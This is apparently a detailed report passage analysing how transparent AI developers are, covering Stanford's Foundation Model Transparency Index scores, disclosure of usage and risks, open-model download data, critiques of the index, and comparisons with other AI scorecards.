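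IBM and Writer were also the only companies to disclose what their models cost. IBM said its model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for searching for good training settings, the final main training run, and later training and experiments. Writer reported $7 million to $8 million, most of it for computing. Investors and customers would need such figures from the largest developers to judge whether their spending can pay off, and the figures are very hard for outsiders to estimate.

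### What companies disclose about the model and its risks

Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned none of the four points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size, general design and the computing needed to answer a request. Many of these companies publish long technical reports or model cards, so even a long document can still omit basic facts. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models theirs derived from, which is one of the details missing from China's registry.

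Companies disclose much more about what their models can do. All except Midjourney published test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model that was trained on a question may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Without a figure for the overlap, a customer comparing two models can't tell how much of the difference in their scores is due to memorization.

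Fewer developers publish risk results. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. The timing matters because people start using a model the day it is released. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model to the public as a "preview". One expert on AI governance called the document "meager" and "worrisome".

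Amazon and the four companies that published risk results named the outside parties they hired to assess risks, but Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. Only IBM released enough for others to repeat its risk tests.

The same pattern holds for safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Eight of the thirteen companies described their safeguards, and five of those eight explained which risk each safeguard was meant to reduce. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of whether their safeguards worked, and outsiders could not repeat those tests.

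### Which kinds of company disclose more

With only 13 companies in the index, one company can change a group's average, and IBM's score is so high that it usually raises the average of the groups that include it.

Developers of open-weight models averaged 50 points and closed developers 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The three best-known open developers (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged just under 30, less than the closed developers. They release their weights without describing the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analyzed 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also gives an example of fuller release, by a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

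The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both markets and 22.5 for the two consumer companies. Wan and colleagues sorted the companies by whether they offered a mobile app on Google's store, a programming interface for their main model, or both. They suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model. A company could be sued over its supplier's training data, whereas someone asking a chatbot for a recipe has little reason to look into that data. IBM appeals to this concern in advertising that contrasts its Granite models with those "trained on pirated data".

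However, all four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, while only two of the seven mixed companies did. Among companies that wrote reports, the business group still leads by 68 to about 36. But Amazon scored 39, about the same as Google and OpenAI, so selling to businesses may give a company a reason to disclose but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, counting xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't. Excluding IBM, the difference is about four points. The companies had already prepared their reports when the Code appeared, and Wan and colleagues don't think the Code influenced the scores. Bommasani helped write the Code, so he had little obvious reason to play down its effect.

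The largest American developers had similar scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues suspect the scores are similar because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

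### Why companies withhold information

Anthropic said for 27 indicators that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged for 33 indicators that it did not publish the information. Google did so for 30, sometimes with reasons specific to the subject.

| Subject | Google's reason for not disclosing |
|---|---|
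| Training data and its sources | Attackers could plant harmful material in the data |
| Computing power and model design | Rivals could learn trade secrets, and attackers could reverse-engineer the model |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to measure it |
| Total cost | The figure is highly confidential business information |
| Some questions on distribution and impact | The measurements are complex |

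Google's case for withholding its computing power figure is the most developed. It argues that rivals and attackers could combine the figure, which may seem harmless alone, with the model's size, its design and a summary of its data to work out how Google built the model. This is a reasonable objection to publishing all four together, but a weaker reason to withhold the computing figure alone. Google also earned no points for basic information about the model, so a rival would have the figure without the details needed to interpret it.

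Wan and colleagues accept that disclosure can involve difficult security trade-offs, but they think companies can answer the index's question about protecting weights with little or no loss of safety. They point out that Anthropic and Google, which cite security concerns on other questions, both earned the point for this one. Their example shows that a company can describe its security measures in general terms and still keep its system secure. It is weaker evidence about training data, because Google worries that attackers could use a list of sources to decide where to plant material.

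The 2025 rules on the five largest sources and on naming whoever holds the information already address some of the practical objections. Google's complaint that there is no standard method for environmental figures is harder to address with a scoring rule, though IBM and Writer gave estimates for energy and water.

Litigation is another likely reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues think that copyright cases discourage developers from describing their training data. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors supports this view. The researchers also suspect that publishing risk results could expose companies to claims from customers who are later harmed by those risks, while good capability results help sell the product. This would explain why three times as many companies publish capability tests as publish risk tests at release.

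The researchers reply that such pressures can't explain the large differences they found. IBM earned all 34 points for inputs while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, although all three were in the same industry. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much a company prioritizes it.

The comparison with IBM shows that a company can publish all this and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence than suggested. IBM's model cost about $10 million, and IBM sells it partly on trust. A developer that spends far more and competes mainly on capability would give away more by describing how it built its model. The same objection applies to Writer, which scored 72 points, because its model cost even less.

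Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the largest developers to disclose more voluntarily. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to increase transparency on several of the subjects developers disclose least about. Stanford University (2025) called for government action when it announced the results, particularly on training data and environmental impact.

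## What is publicly known about where models are distributed and used?

The public can learn very little about how many people use a model, where they are or what they do with it. Wan and colleagues found that nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition of the Stanford index named their top distribution channels, but none gave detailed usage figures for its flagship model. More is known about open-weight models, because the download site Hugging Face shows how often people download a model and which new models others have built from it. But download counts can be very different from the number of users.

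### What a developer must disclose

Twenty of the index's 100 indicators concern a model's release, usage data and impact. These are the main ones on distribution and use:

| Subject | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Main channels | The model's five largest distribution channels |
| Quantization | Whether the developer serves a compressed copy of the model in those channels |
| Versions | How it labels, updates and withdraws versions, and how it tells users |
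| Channels with usage data | The channels that give the developer data on use |
| Amount of usage | How much people use the model |
| Kinds of use | A representative, anonymized dataset that sorts requests into categories |
| Geography | Usage statistics for different places |
| Products | The five main products of its own and the five main outside products that use the model, with monthly active users for its own |
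| Customers | The split between consumers and businesses, the five largest business customers and the five largest government contracts |

Quantization stores a model's parameters with less precision, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 4, for example, shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size. The smaller version may give somewhat worse answers, so two cloud companies could sell versions of different quality under the same model name. Unless a host discloses which version it serves, outsiders have to run tests to find out.

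The indicator on channels with usage data helps readers judge any usage total a developer publishes. A developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock may see none of the requests made there, so its total would leave out Bedrock customers. If the developer lists the channels it has data for, readers know what the total covers.

### What the 13 companies disclosed

On average, companies earned 69 percent of the points for release, 25 percent for usage data and 29 percent for impact, which covers products and customers. The release score is high partly because it includes points for terms of use and a log of changes, which all 13 companies publish.

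| Developer | Usage data (out of 5) | Impact (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 5 | 6 |
| IBM | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 5 |
| Midjourney | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI | 0 | 0 |

AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned 27 of the 42 points that companies received in these two groups. The other ten companies together earned 15 out of a possible 120. Those ten include the developers of the best-known chatbots, so less is publicly known about the models that probably have the most users.

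A high score doesn't always mean that a company published usage figures. No company gave detailed usage statistics. Writer still earned the point for amount of usage, presumably by naming who holds the figures it lacks, but the public can't find out how much people use its model.

OpenAI's only point in the usage data group was for its policy on keeping and deleting users' data. Customers can learn from the policy how long their chats will stay on OpenAI's servers, but not how many people use o3 (the model the researchers assessed) or in which countries. Anthropic scored higher, largely because it had published an analysis of one million consumer conversations and a study of the economic tasks people perform with Claude.

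Google said it was complicated to measure which distribution channels and effects mattered most. This is a fair reason not to rank outside products precisely, since Google may not know how heavily another company's app relies on Gemini. It is less convincing for Google's own products, whose users it can count.

Disclosure about versions is also uneven. Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not explain how they label and retire versions. A company that builds on a model can learn what has already changed from a change log, but it also needs to know how long the old version will remain available, because it may have to retest its product before switching. Amazon said it didn't publish a versioning protocol for its Nova models, although Bedrock labels every model with its lifecycle stage.

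### IBM and Anthropic side by side

Stanford CRFM's published answers for IBM and its *Anthropic Transparency Report* show that the two companies describe the distribution of their models very differently.

| Subject | IBM, Granite 3.3 | Anthropic, Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them from Hugging Face under a permissive licence | Closed, to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property" |
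| Special access | Names Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary | Names the American and British government AI institutes; says that some customers also get early access, but not how many |
| Point for special access | Yes | No |
| Points for release | 8 out of 8 | 6 out of 8 |
| Points for usage data | 4 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Points for impact | 6 out of 7 | 2 out of 7 |

IBM also says that its own staff test early copies of a model and that, about a week before release, it sends the weights to launch partners so that they can have the model running on their platforms on the first day. A new first digit in the version number means a major change in the model's design, and a new second digit means a smaller update. Users of IBM's own platform, watsonx.ai, get at least 90 days' notice before IBM withdraws a model. The dated change log shows, for example, that Granite 3.1 arrived on 18 December 2024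 and could handle 128,000 tokens of text at once, up from 4,000.

Anthropic objected to the question about special access, saying it wasn't clear how the number of early customers "reflects how responsible we are being". The number may be a poor measure of responsibility, but it would help show how widely Claude 4 was distributed before its public release. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's answer even roughly how many companies were using the model at that stage.

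IBM discloses more about how its models reach customers, but Anthropic, despite its lower score, discloses more about what customers do with them. Anthropic runs Claude itself in its main channels and has published findings about what people ask it, whereas IBM can't observe what people do with a Granite model they have downloaded.

### The Partnership on AI study

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what 13 organizations publish about their models' effects after release. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other technology companies founded Partnership on AI, a non-profit, in 2016, and the report covers all four of those named companies. Its two researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They assessed four practices, divided into 19 more specific activities, according to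 Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

Nine of the 13 organizations are also in the Stanford index. The other four are the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI.

The study rates the progress of "practice leaders" separately from that of the rest of the field. The examples in the table come from its 2025 predecessor, by Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*.

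| Practice | Examples | Leaders' progress | Progress of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Use by place, industry and purpose; total chat time; applications built on the model | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Indicators for jobs, the environment and AI-generated content | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Safety incidents, broken rules and the company's response | Moderate | Limited |
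| Share user feedback | What users report and what the company does about it | Moderate | Moderate |

Partnership on AI rates the rest of the field on usage information as "Limited" in one table on its web page and "Moderate" in another. The correct rating is therefore uncertain, but the leaders are ahead in either case.

These results are compatible with the low Stanford scores for usage data because the two studies measure different things. Pratt and Tanjaya rate progress, and the leaders can make significant progress by publishing studies of what people use AI for. The Stanford researchers give points for disclosing specific facts about one flagship model. A company could publish a detailed study of its users' conversations and still lose points because it didn't disclose the total number of requests or its largest customers.

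Pratt and Tanjaya conclude that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But it remains unknown how common harm and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the researchers found no comparable information about other kinds of misuse. Some companies voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society.

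Even with usage figures, a count of detected cases isn't enough to work out how common misuse is. If a developer announces that it has closed 10,000 accounts for fraud, a reader would need to know both how many accounts it has and roughly how many fraudsters it missed. Estimating the number missed requires research into how well the developer's detection works.

Pratt and Tanjaya also found that developers that host their own services can track how and why people use a model without compromising privacy. Developers of open-weight models can't do this when others host the models. In 2025, Tanjaya and Pratt had already listed this scattered deployment as one of five main obstacles and called for research on how to collect the information. A year later, the follow-up study reported that practical difficulties still hindered reporting on the effects of open models.

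### Family trees of open-weight models

Outsiders can partly trace how open-weight models spread by looking at the derivative models people share. Ecosystem Graphs, an early attempt by Stanford researchers to map such connections, covered a preliminary set of 128 models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models, every public model on Hugging Face at the time.

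Researchers have built family trees of models from the tags that people attach to models they upload. A tag can identify the "base model" and how the uploader changed it, such as by training it further on new data (fine-tuning), compressing it, attaching a small add-on called an adapter, or merging it with another model. A program can follow these tags from each model to its parent until it reaches a model with no recorded parent.

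The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contained 147 models. Of the 18 direct descendants of IBM's original, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, but the family still reached five generations. IBM could not easily have supplied this information, since outside developers made many of the models and didn't need its permission.

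The trees also show that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation to the next, and sometimes depart from the terms of the original model. A business could therefore download a descendant whose licence seems to allow commercial use and later discover that the original developer had forbidden it. Documentation tends to get shorter too. About a third of the models had no model card, the page that describes a model, and half of the existing cards had fewer than about 240 words.

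If an uploader doesn't tag a model's parent, the tree lacks that connection, and a company that adapts a model for its own use may never upload the result. Spam is another problem. Lambert and Brand (2026) ignored descendants with five or fewer downloads in *The ATOM Report*, a separate study of about 1,500 leading open language models, but still found that spam had caused most of a jump in their figures for June 2024.

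Still, family trees roughly show which models other developers choose to build on. Lambert and Brand found that 69 percent of new derivative models in February 2026 were built on Alibaba's Qwen, up from 1 percent in January 2024. The share built on Meta's Llama peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026. China's registry has no field for base models, so it could not have shown this change.

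### What download counts measure

Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads for the previous 30 days. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal records to extend the download data back to June 2020. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave the team data that outsiders could not have collected. Lambert and Brand combined older figures from Hugging Face with public counts they collected daily.

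| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds, including image and speech models | About 1,500 leading language models |
| What counts as a download | No more than one per user per day | Any request for a model's files |
| Other filters | Leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads; many rankings count only a model's first year | Remove unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 |
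| Total downloads | 2.2 billion | 2.04 billion |

Both studies found that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, but their estimates of the lead differ greatly. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1 percent of downloads to Chinese developers and 15.8 percent to American ones. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models up to March 2026, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European ones, so Chinese models account for 56 percent of the combined total.

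Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, more than half of the downloads were for models from individuals or international online groups, which the researchers didn't assign to a country. Many of these groups repackage other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent of the downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. When someone downloads its copy of a Qwen model, the researchers credit the group in some parts of the study and Alibaba in others, and they consider both choices valid.

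Both studies assign a download to the country where the model's developer has its headquarters, so a student in Brazil who downloads Qwen adds to China's total. Neither set of national figures therefore shows where people use the models, although a reader could easily mistake a chart of "downloads by country" for the geographic statistics that the Stanford index asks developers to publish.

### Why downloads are not users

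Automated software accounts for many downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, use automated tests that download OPT-125M. Suppose these tests downloaded the model 50 times a day from one account. A simple count would show 18,250 downloads in a year, even if nobody used the model for anything else. The rule of one download per user per day would reduce this to 365, and counting only downloads from a model's first year would now exclude them all.

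Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. A hospital group could download a model once, copy it to its own servers and let 5,000 employees use it every day, and Hugging Face would record one download. Cloud companies can keep their own copies too, so a model with millions of users may need very few downloads. People can also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope, which neither study counts.

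Automated downloads probably favour small models, which are quick to download and need little compute to test. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia, OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. This may help explain why Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek in Lambert and Brand's count but behind it in the stricter count by Longpre and colleagues, where DeepSeek has 9.6 percent and Qwen has 4.6 percent.

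Lambert and Brand try to correct for model size by comparing each model's downloads with those of others in its size class. By this measure, the most successful large models include OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had about 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than expected. The adjustment makes comparisons of popularity fairer, but it can't show how many people use a downloaded model.

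Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are nevertheless a reasonable guide to broad trends, because they agree with other evidence. They note that Chinese models also lead in traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models at many hosts, though the leading companies differ. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter and Xiaomi had 27.2 percent, while Qwen had by far the most downloads. Longpre and colleagues consider downloads more reliable than OpenRouter's figures, which come from a limited group of users and overrepresent models that have no programming interface elsewhere.

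## What do changes in transparency scores mean, and do other indices agree?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but most of that fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported "a significant decline from last year", and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated the figures as evidence that AI companies had grown less transparent. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about 6 points. Several of them did stop publishing kinds of information they used to publish, so part of the fall reflects a real loss of transparency.

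### The nine companies in both editions

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who first wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
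| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

Wan and colleagues give five of the 2024 scores directly, and the scores for Amazon, Anthropic and Google follow from the changes they report. AI21 Labs' score of 75 comes from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). The two averages are based on the nine companies' totals of 498 points in 2024 and 443 in 2025.

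The other 11 points of the headline fall come from companies that appear in only one of the two editions. Five developers dropped out after 2024. They had averaged 62.6 points and raised that year's average by 2.6. The highest scorer among them, with 85, was the group behind StarCoder, an open programming model. In 2025 the researchers added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5 points and lowered the average by 8.5.

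The 2024 average also made the industry look more transparent than it was, because the researchers scored only companies that had agreed to write a report. They asked xAI, for example, but it did not take part, so its secrecy did not lower the average. In 2025 they scored xAI anyway, and the average fell partly because they no longer left out companies that didn't cooperate.

Even the 6-point fall in the average depends heavily on a few companies. The average would have risen by 1.6 points without Meta and Mistral, and fallen by 14.6 without IBM and Writer. The median change was also a 6-point fall, and seven of the nine companies lost points, so it's reasonable to say the typical company's score fell.

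Six companies have been in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They averaged about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Wan and colleagues write that scores have returned to their 2023 level. That is roughly true of the overall average, but these six companies still averaged about 7 points more in 2025 than in 2023.

The six companies' ranking changed more than their average score. Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent of the six in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. Meta's score fell by 23 points over the period, while AI21 Labs' rose by 41.

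### New questions and fewer company-written reports

Comparing the same companies doesn't remove the effect of changing the indicators, since 55 of the 100 were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged. Some of the adapted indicators became stricter and others easier, so it isn't obvious whether the new list lowered or raised scores. The earlier scoring was lenient. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point.

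The cleanest test would be to compare the nine companies' average scores on the nine unchanged questions. Wan and colleagues instead give examples of changed answers. These show that some companies disclosed less, but not how much less the group disclosed as a whole.

The way the researchers collected the answers also changed. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The average score of the seven that wrote reports in both years fell from 56.0 to 54.1. Anthropic and Mistral account for 42 of the 55 points that the nine companies lost in total.

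The missing reports do not account for all 42 points. Mistral's assessed model was the downloadable Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025. Mistral's score for data, computing and other inputs fell from 15 points to zero. Anthropic lost only 5 points, perhaps because its staff corrected and discussed the researchers' draft at length.

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others. Companies decide whether to write a report, and those willing to disclose little have less reason to do so, so the gap doesn't show that xAI would have scored 54 if it had written one.

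The change between 2023 and 2024 gives a better idea of what a report can do, because the questions and the standard for earning a point stayed the same. The researchers also assessed three companies on the same model both times:

| Company and model | 2023, from public information | 2024, from the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |

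Jurassic-2's score tripled because AI21 Labs used the report to publish a great deal about the model, which did not itself need to change. OpenAI added almost nothing about GPT-4; its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74 percent to 30 percent. The number that agreed halved, even though the researchers contacted more companies in 2025 (23, up from 19). This is arguably stronger evidence of a decline than the average score, since it doesn't depend on the wording of the indicators.

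### Facts that companies no longer disclose

The clearest evidence that transparency has declined is a company refusing to disclose a fact about its new model that it disclosed about its old one.

| Company | What it disclosed in 2024 | What it disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens of training data | Nothing on the amount |
| AI21 Labs | Training computing of 6.00×10²³ operations, with estimates of energy and carbon emissions | None of these figures |
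| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing | No supplier |
| OpenAI | How reviewers and automated checks find misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans users | That the model can refuse to make an image if a request may break the rules |
| Meta | Categories of request that its model should refuse | No comparable list, and no technical report for Llama 4 |
| Meta | Training hardware: 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and total processing hours, but not the number of chips |

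AI21 Labs is the most telling case because it still has the third-highest score. In 2024 it estimated its energy use at 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. A year later, instead of giving an estimate, it wrote that its computing suppliers had sustainability and carbon offset programmes. The later answer is harder to excuse because the company evidently knew how to produce the figure.

A company can lose a point without readers learning less. Meta reported 7.38 million processing hours for Llama 4 on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. Multiplying the two gives a ceiling of about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours for the chips, excluding cooling and other equipment. The number of chips Meta gave in 2024 isn't enough for that calculation, which also requires knowing how long the chips ran. Meta still lost the hardware point because the question requires both the type and the amount of hardware.

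A company can also keep a point while giving a less precise answer. AI21 Labs used to list 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. It now says that it used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 percent of them from Nvidia, and it still gets the point.

### The case against the index

In 2023, soon after the index's first edition, the open research group EleutherAI published a long critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Nathan Lambert, who later co-wrote the ATOM Report on open-model downloads, was one of its four authors. All four had a stake in the matter because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, a multilingual model in the index, or belonged to institutions that had.

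The critics mainly object that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. BLOOM-Z came from BigScience, an international research collaboration that published its methods and released the weights. The model lost points because BigScience did not say how it handled users' data, although it ran no service that collected any. It also lost points because BigScience did not know which industries used the freely downloadable model, and the critics thought that secretly tracking users would be a serious breach of trust. They counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a project like BigScience.

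The critics also objected to how the index weights topics. Every indicator is worth one point, so a topic counts for more if the researchers ask more questions about it. The critics calculated that access to a model's weights and training data, which lets other scientists check a developer's claims, was worth 3 points out of 100. A project that concentrated on releasing its data, model and tests could score as low as 30. GPT-4 scored 48, including half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had revealed nothing of substance about how it was built.

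The critics also predicted that companies would treat the index as a "pay-to-win game" by hiring people to write something for every question. The following year's results give this some support. Scores on the treatment of data workers rose from 17 percent to 50 percent, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside workers. Without those three, the figure was 36 percent. Twelve of the 14 developers described their models' risks, but only five tested for unintended harm and four for deliberate misuse.

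Some of the critique concerned factual errors. The researchers had marked BLOOM-Z as not naming the owner of the computers that trained it, although a paper linked from its documentation did. The critics gave BLOOM-Z 85 points, while the index had given it 53. Part of this gap comes from judgement, since the critics awarded points for questions they considered inapplicable.

| Complaint in 2023 | What later editions did |
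|---|---|
| Researchers overlooked published documents | Since 2024, companies can write their own reports, and all of them can correct drafts |
| Vague descriptions earn points | Stricter wording for several questions in 2025 |
| Developers that rent computers may not know their energy use | Since 2025, a point for naming who holds the figure |
| Nobody outside can see how far scores moved after companies objected | The 2025 paper reports an average rise of 9.71 points |
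| Many questions don't suit research projects | Continued to select only companies, as the first edition had |
| Detectors of AI-written text don't work, so asking about them invites false claims | The 2025 edition still has a question on detecting AI-made content |
| All questions carry equal weight | No change |

The researchers have included only companies in the index since the first edition. That edition treated BLOOM-Z as the work of Hugging Face, although Hugging Face was one of several contributors. They describe the 2025 index as a measure of AI companies and leave out non-profit and academic developers because those developers' practices differ from companies' practices. This avoids judging research projects by commercial standards but leaves them unranked. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that non-profit developers such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI are often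 leaders in transparency. A reader who sees only the index could conclude that IBM is the most transparent developer in the world, although the researchers compared it only with other companies.

Lambert, one of the index's critics, reviewed the new indicators before the 2025 edition, but the researchers kept the equal weights. Wan and colleagues also calculated each company's average across 15 topics, which gives a topic with four questions the same weight as one with 12. On this measure, Anthropic rises from 46 to 52 and Meta from 31 to 37, but the ranking hardly changes. Amazon passes Google, and Meta passes DeepSeek.

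That test keeps the same range of topics. The ranking would change much more if a scorecard counted only what other scientists need to study or rebuild a model, which is the kind of transparency the critics cared about most.

Companies can also influence their scores by choosing which model is assessed. In 2024 each company named its own flagship, and Microsoft chose Phi-2, an open-weight research model. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could raise its score by choosing its most transparent model, and that they lacked the inside knowledge to confirm that a chosen model was the company's most important.

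### Whether the index causes disclosure

The index prompted disclosures in 2024. Companies released 233 pieces of information that had not been public before, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without them the average would have been about 44, much closer to the averages for 2023 and 2025. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. It probably would not have published those figures then if nobody had asked for them.

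Being ranked may not make companies more open in the long run. In 2024, the eight developers that had been in the 2023 edition were only about one point ahead of the six newcomers. Both groups had just received the same request, so the request itself probably mattered more than having been ranked before.

Bommasani and colleagues compare their transparency index with a study of face recognition software. In 2017, researchers showed that three companies' products worked much worse for some groups of people than for others. A year later those products had improved considerably, while products from two companies outside the first study had gaps as wide as the three had originally shown. The results for those two companies gave a rough idea of what would have happened without the publicity. The index has no such comparison, because every company scored in 2024 had volunteered to write a report.

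Companies have other reasons to take part. Some told the researchers that their customers had asked how transparent their products were. This pressure came from the customers, though the index may have given them a convenient list of questions.

The 2025 results are mixed. Seven companies lost points, and AI21 Labs withheld facts that it had provided a year earlier in response to the same kind of request. But eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their systems, 11 had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index.

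The index may have a more lasting effect through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. Companies can ignore a questionnaire from Stanford with little consequence, as 16 of the 23 contacted in 2025 did, but a legal duty is harder to ignore.

### What other scorecards measure

The Openness Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is closer to what the critics wanted. It rates individual models on how freely people can obtain and use the weights, and on what the developer discloses about its training methods and data. Among the 14 models whose results Stanford HAI reproduces, K2 Think and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 are the most open, with 16 points each. Ten of the 14 have exactly 6 points for availability, which looks like the maximum for that part, so Stanford HAI's description of the scale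 as running to 100 seems doubtful. The order of the models is therefore safer to use than the size of their scores.

The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, also focuses on openness. Its editors rate each feature of a model, such as its training data, code, licence and documentation, as open, partly open or closed. They do this to test developers' claims that their models are open source, so the ranking is not designed for closed models such as Claude. Meta's Llama models have ranked low because Meta releases the weights without the training data.

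The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies on how well they manage risk, including their testing, governance and plans for controlling much more capable systems. Public disclosure is only part of the grade, so a developer that openly described poor safety practices could do well on the Stanford index and badly on this one.

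Anthropic and Meta show how much the choice of scorecard matters.

| Scorecard | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 46, fourth of 13 | 31, ninth of 13 |
| Openness Index, early 2026 | 2 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the lowest of 14 models | 5 for Llama 4 Maverick, joint second-lowest |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | C+, the joint top grade | A grade in the D range |

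Anthropic leads on two of the three, and the detailed Stanford scores show why. Meta disclosed more about its model and how it was built, earning 75 percent of the points for basic model information to Anthropic's 25 percent, and 22 percent of the points for computing to Anthropic's zero. Anthropic disclosed more about how it manages its model, earning 80 percent of the points for safeguards to Meta's zero, and all the points for acceptable use rules to Meta's 40 percent.

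The Openness Index leaves out most of the subjects Anthropic does well on and gives credit for downloadable weights, which Meta provides. The AI Safety Index gives Meta little credit for its weights and relies heavily on the kind of testing and planning that Anthropic describes. Neither company's rank is wrong, because people need different things from a developer. A scientist who wants to examine a model's parameters can do more with Llama, but Anthropic publishes more for a business worried about misuse.

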